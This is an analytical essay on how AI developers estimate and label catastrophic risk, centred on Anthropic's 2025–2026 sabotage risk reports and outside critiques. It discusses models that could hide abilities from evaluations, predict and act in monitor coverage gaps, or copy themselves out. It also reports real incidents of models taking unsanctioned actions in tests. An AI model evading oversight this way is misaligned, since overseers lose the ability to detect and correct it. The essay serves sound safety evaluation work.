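Someone still has to supply the probabilities for the individual parts. Barrett and colleagues tried getting them from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, assigned to 40 expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, then saw a summary of the panel's answers and could answer again, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

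They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information, and its probabilities were less extreme. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

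The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the one that serious attacks might stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

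That consistency makes the method easy to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are right. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles the prompts assign. GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges in FermiEval were also far too narrow. Newer models would probably do better, but good calibration on ordinary forecasting questions can't show whether a panel can tell 99% from 99.9%, as these safety cases require.

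Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can produce such numbers reliably. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantifying confidence negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the calculations mainly to compare arguments and find weak points. That use is easier to defend because an error that affects two versions of an argument equally may not change which one looks stronger.

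### Looking for flaws before release

When most of the risk comes from a possible mistake in the argument, the best way to reduce the risk is to look for the mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend having others repeat the calculations independently and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, but they offer no data for this.

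Barrett and colleagues want some of these critics to come from outside the company, because developers have a motive to conclude that their own system is safe. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

They leave open whether finding and fixing a flaw should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. I think this depends on what the flaw suggests about the rest of the argument. If a thorough search finds only one isolated error, the repaired argument is more trustworthy than the original. But a basic error found in a brief search probably means there are others, so confidence should stay below its original level even after the repair.

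## When developers call a risk very low

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several of its safety arguments and had outsiders review some of them. The series shows what happened to its claims of "very low" risk as its models improved, critics read the arguments and mistakes came to light.

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run that assessed the models in use in the summer of 2025.

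| Published | Main models covered | Anthropic's rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

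In April, Anthropic was asking whether the model might act on its own in ways that make later disasters much more likely, and gave a proportional rise of 50% or more as an example. These ratings don't give the chance of a catastrophe itself. If the chance of a global catastrophe from future AI is 2%, sabotage that raised it to 3% would count. A one in 1,000 chance of the model doing this would add one in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe.

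The first conclusion was stated with more confidence than some of its premises. Anthropic (2025) was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no coherent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. If that means 80% confidence in each claim, and sabotage requires both claims to be false, the chance that both are false is 4% even if they are independent. The safeguards and the rest of the argument would have to cut that risk fortyfold to bring it down to one in 1,000.

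By April, Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged the errors harmless at Mythos Preview's level of ability but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

The two ratings are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic corrected the system card (the published account of a model's tests) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary listed alignment risk as "low" and the body listed it as "very low". Less than two months later, the official rating was "low".

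### The argument behind "low"

In the August report, Anthropic set out its reasoning as a series of numbered claims. It defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It then divided misalignment into kinds and, for each, multiplied three things:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented.

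"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in particular ones.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
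| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two more claims deal with what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that eight pathways to harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in code, cover enough of the danger. Claim 8 is that the risk from people or models deliberately causing misalignment is low.

Nearly all of the case for very low risk depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The absence of alarming behaviour is good evidence that a model is safe if the model can't hide what it is doing, but very little evidence if it can. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

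The claim that risk is very low has become harder to support over time. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks was limited. By April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours or days. Anthropic ranked the later Mythos 5.1, in its system card, among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

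The April assessment had a similar dependence. Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt harm and how likely an attempt was to succeed, but it used tests of covert capabilities for both. A model that was better at hiding than those tests showed could both pass the alignment assessment and evade the monitors, so the two estimates can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

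Anthropic wrote in August that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The change was sensible, but it makes the remark about "very low" hard to interpret. In Ord and colleagues' formula, doubt about an argument is part of the risk, so "very low" describes only the case where the argument is right.

### What the critics doubt

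The most detailed public criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought Claim 1 was probably true for now but was sceptical of the evidence, which comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them, so poor results are least reliable for the models that are most important to detect.

Mowshowitz rejected Claim 6, in which Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment must already have escaped every check so far, so the relevant figure is how often safeguards work against a model that has already got past them. That figure must be lower than how often they work in general.

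Claim 5 relies partly on the fact that a model would probably have to try a harmful action many times, while the monitors need to catch it only once. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a quarter of the potentially harmful actions taken through its most common coding tools. If a monitor like this recognised half of the harmful actions it checked, it would have a 93% chance of flagging at least one of twenty attempts. Anthropic passes this monitor's flags through a second stage, which cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two test cases also discarded most of the correct flags. If the second stage lost 60% of the correct flags, the chance of catching at least one attempt would fall to 64%.

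Both figures are based on the assumption that the monitor sees a random selection of actions. Anthropic conceded that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. A model that acted only in those gaps could make any number of attempts without the monitor seeing them.

Recent incidents also provide evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices problems. Its cybersecurity tests had given models unintended internet access, and it found the resulting break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through about 141,000 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) records that this search missed some transcripts and that a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Separately, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real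 people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute disclosed this ten days before the August report came out, but Anthropic did not publish *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) until October.

Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 7 resembles a familiar rule in machine learning, that a model's score on its own training examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Anthropic listed eight pathways and explained how it would handle each. Those explanations would be good evidence about unlisted pathways only if Anthropic had built its defences before writing the list.

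Claim 8 raises a simpler problem. If the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the total risk can't be very low, because the total is at least as large as any of its parts. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to apply only to misalignment that arises naturally through the eight pathways. In that case, the overall rating would have to be at least "low", whatever Anthropic decided about uncertainty.

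After reading the report, Mowshowitz still thought a near-term catastrophe was unlikely, but he was slightly less confident because he had expected stronger arguments. He would have been inclined to call the risk "medium".

The April rating had met similar doubts. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion depends on how reliably the assessment would detect a misaligned model. If it would catch nine in ten such models and never flag a safe one, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by ten, but if it would catch only half, the odds double. Anthropic also cited the good record of earlier models, an argument that Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* called weak. Anthropic itself had given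 that argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized how Anthropic supported them. METR (2026) said it was more confident in the conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

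The clearest case is METR's May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of the February risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to the review, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

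METR considered this little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could replace researchers.

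The missing reply is a smaller problem than the survey's reliance on opinions about the model, because colleagues who use it in similar ways may share the same blind spot. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all had answered no, up to about 17% of researchers could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The limit is 18% with 15 replies, or 26% if the missing person would have said yes.

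METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. METR agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and a lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

The rating was apparently correct, but calibration is a property of many claims, and the same habits will produce the next one. Suppose 100 developers each have good grounds for 90% confidence that their model is safe. Each then adds a survey result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and announces 99.9% confidence. The evidence supports odds of only 27 to 1, or about 96%. Three or four of the 100 models would be dangerous, whereas the announcements implied only a one in ten chance that any were. More than 95 of the developers would be right that their model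 was safe, even though none had grounds for 99.9% confidence.

Evidence that arrives after release can justify a reader's confidence later, but not the earlier decision to release. A developer who relies on the absence of incidents in public use has to take the risk before measuring it.

In an August report, Anthropic changed its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that the company had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That gap presumably explains the change. No known disaster followed, so the February rating would have seemed correct to anyone judging it by its outcome, even though it assumed safeguards that were missing from part of the system.

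In assessing automated research, Anthropic has moved towards measurement. By August it was testing whether models could find the cause of problems its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. But it wrote that it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

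### What "very low" means without a number

Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Intelligence agencies discovered long ago that people can read very different odds into such words. In 1951 a CIA estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against to 80 to 20 in favour.

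Some institutions now define words like "unlikely" numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%. In the US intelligence standard, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. These scales suit forecasts of rainfall or elections, but none of their terms distinguishes a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

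Definitions don't fully solve the problem, because readers still interpret the words in their own way. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports. Readers took the most extreme phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had the definitions to hand. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. When a developer calls a risk "very low", the developer may therefore mean one in 50 while readers think of one in 100,000, or the reverse.

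"Low risk" is also vaguer than "unlikely", because a risk combines the probability of harm with its size. Anthropic's August claims use both kinds of description, calling some misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from other misalignment "low". A one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths and a one in a million chance of a billion deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, but someone deciding how to prevent those deaths would want to know which risk they faced.

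A broad category also hides changes in risk. If "very low" covers everything between one in a million and one in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold between two reports without the rating changing. In April Anthropic partly avoided this by adding that the risk was higher than for previous models, but it didn't say how much higher.

### "Does not reach" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate capabilities rather than risks. Google DeepMind states whether a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could cause severe harm without safeguards. OpenAI uses "high" and "critical" thresholds similarly. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because the company could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities.

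The same evidence can support either phrase, even though they sound like opposites. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, they can truthfully write both that the model, in their judgement, does not reach the threshold and that they cannot rule the ability out. The choice of phrase mainly indicates what the developer intends to do. A developer that takes precautions unless it can rule the ability out will act on a 10% chance, while one that waits until a model has clearly reached the threshold won't.

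A statement about capability also leaves out much of what determines the risk. Good safeguards may keep a model with a dangerous ability fairly safe, and a model below every threshold may still do harm that no threshold describes. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

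AI crosses that threshold when it has doubled the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began speeding it up. Anthropic thought AI had accelerated progress somewhat but not yet doubled its pace. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so even with a precise threshold, two careful evaluators can disagree about which side a model falls on.

In November 2026, Anthropic made a similar judgement about biology, concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Earlier in the year, Anthropic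 had also narrowed the higher threshold to whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, so a model could stay below it and still help in some other way.

### Who has to prove what

Releasing a dangerous model may cause irreversible harm. But withholding a safe one denies people its benefits, including in medicine and in defence against attacks, and may leave the market to a less careful developer.

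The earlier rule for acting on a model's answer also applies to releasing a model. Suppose withholding a safe model does society 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 10,000. If the chance of danger is one in 1,000, releasing the model does 10 units of harm on average and withholding it does about 1, which is a reason to withhold it. If the chance is one in 100,000, releasing it does 0.1 units on average and withholding it still does about 1, which is a reason to release it. Someone could call either chance "very low", so that phrase isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

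When nobody can tell which figure is right, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model is released if critics have to show that it is dangerous, and delayed if the developer has to show that it is safe. Because a mistaken release could do so much more harm here than a mistaken delay, there is a good case for placing the burden on the developer, who also has the best access to the evidence and collects most of the revenue while others share the harm. The case weakens as the harms from the two mistakes become closer in size. A standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for it openly.

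Anthropic formally accepts this burden in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the company also judges whether it has met the burden. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the policy's design rests on flexibility and a "strong argument", and concluded that outsiders are mainly being asked to trust the company. The terms can also change quickly. Anthropic's version history lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some revisions may well be improvements, but they can change what "has not crossed the threshold" means from one report to the next.

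Developers rarely make a single decision about whether to release a model. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a small group of customers, and it has no plans to release Model 2, though its own staff use it heavily. Most of the sabotage pathways run through a developer's internal systems, so withholding a model from the public does little to reduce those risks. Anthropic therefore reviewed Model 2's risks before using it widely inside the company, and began with a limited deployment where controls were better. The review was much shorter than the one for a public report, and most of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model.

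### Numbers, outside reviewers and recorded forecasts

The usual objection to stating a number is that it suggests more precision than anyone has. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that its staff have no consensus on them. It could publish their separate estimates. Suppose nine reviewers put a risk at one in 100,000 and the tenth puts it at one in 100. Their average is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth reviewer's estimate. Readers would want to know what that reviewer had noticed, but a shared rating of "very low" would hide the disagreement from them.

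Numbers also make an argument easier to check. If Anthropic had given a numerical range for each of its eight claims, readers could have multiplied and added the ranges to see whether they supported the overall rating, and the difficulty with Claim 8 would have been obvious. The ranges could be wide, since even an honest estimate of "between one in 10,000 and one in 100" is enough to show that a particular safety standard has not been met.

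The value of an outside review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers with only the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover that a filter was switched off. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on that information.

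Both reviews also came late. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date the August report applied to, by which time Anthropic had been using the models for months. A review that late can only affect later decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report.

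If developers recorded their forecasts, the reviewers could score them. Before publishing in February, Anthropic could have written down the probability that an outside reviewer would find part of its evidence inadequate, that someone would find a factual error in the report, and that the company would raise one of its own ratings within a year. All three had happened by August. A forecaster who gave each event a 5% probability would have a total log loss of 9.0, compared with 2.1 for one who gave each 50%.
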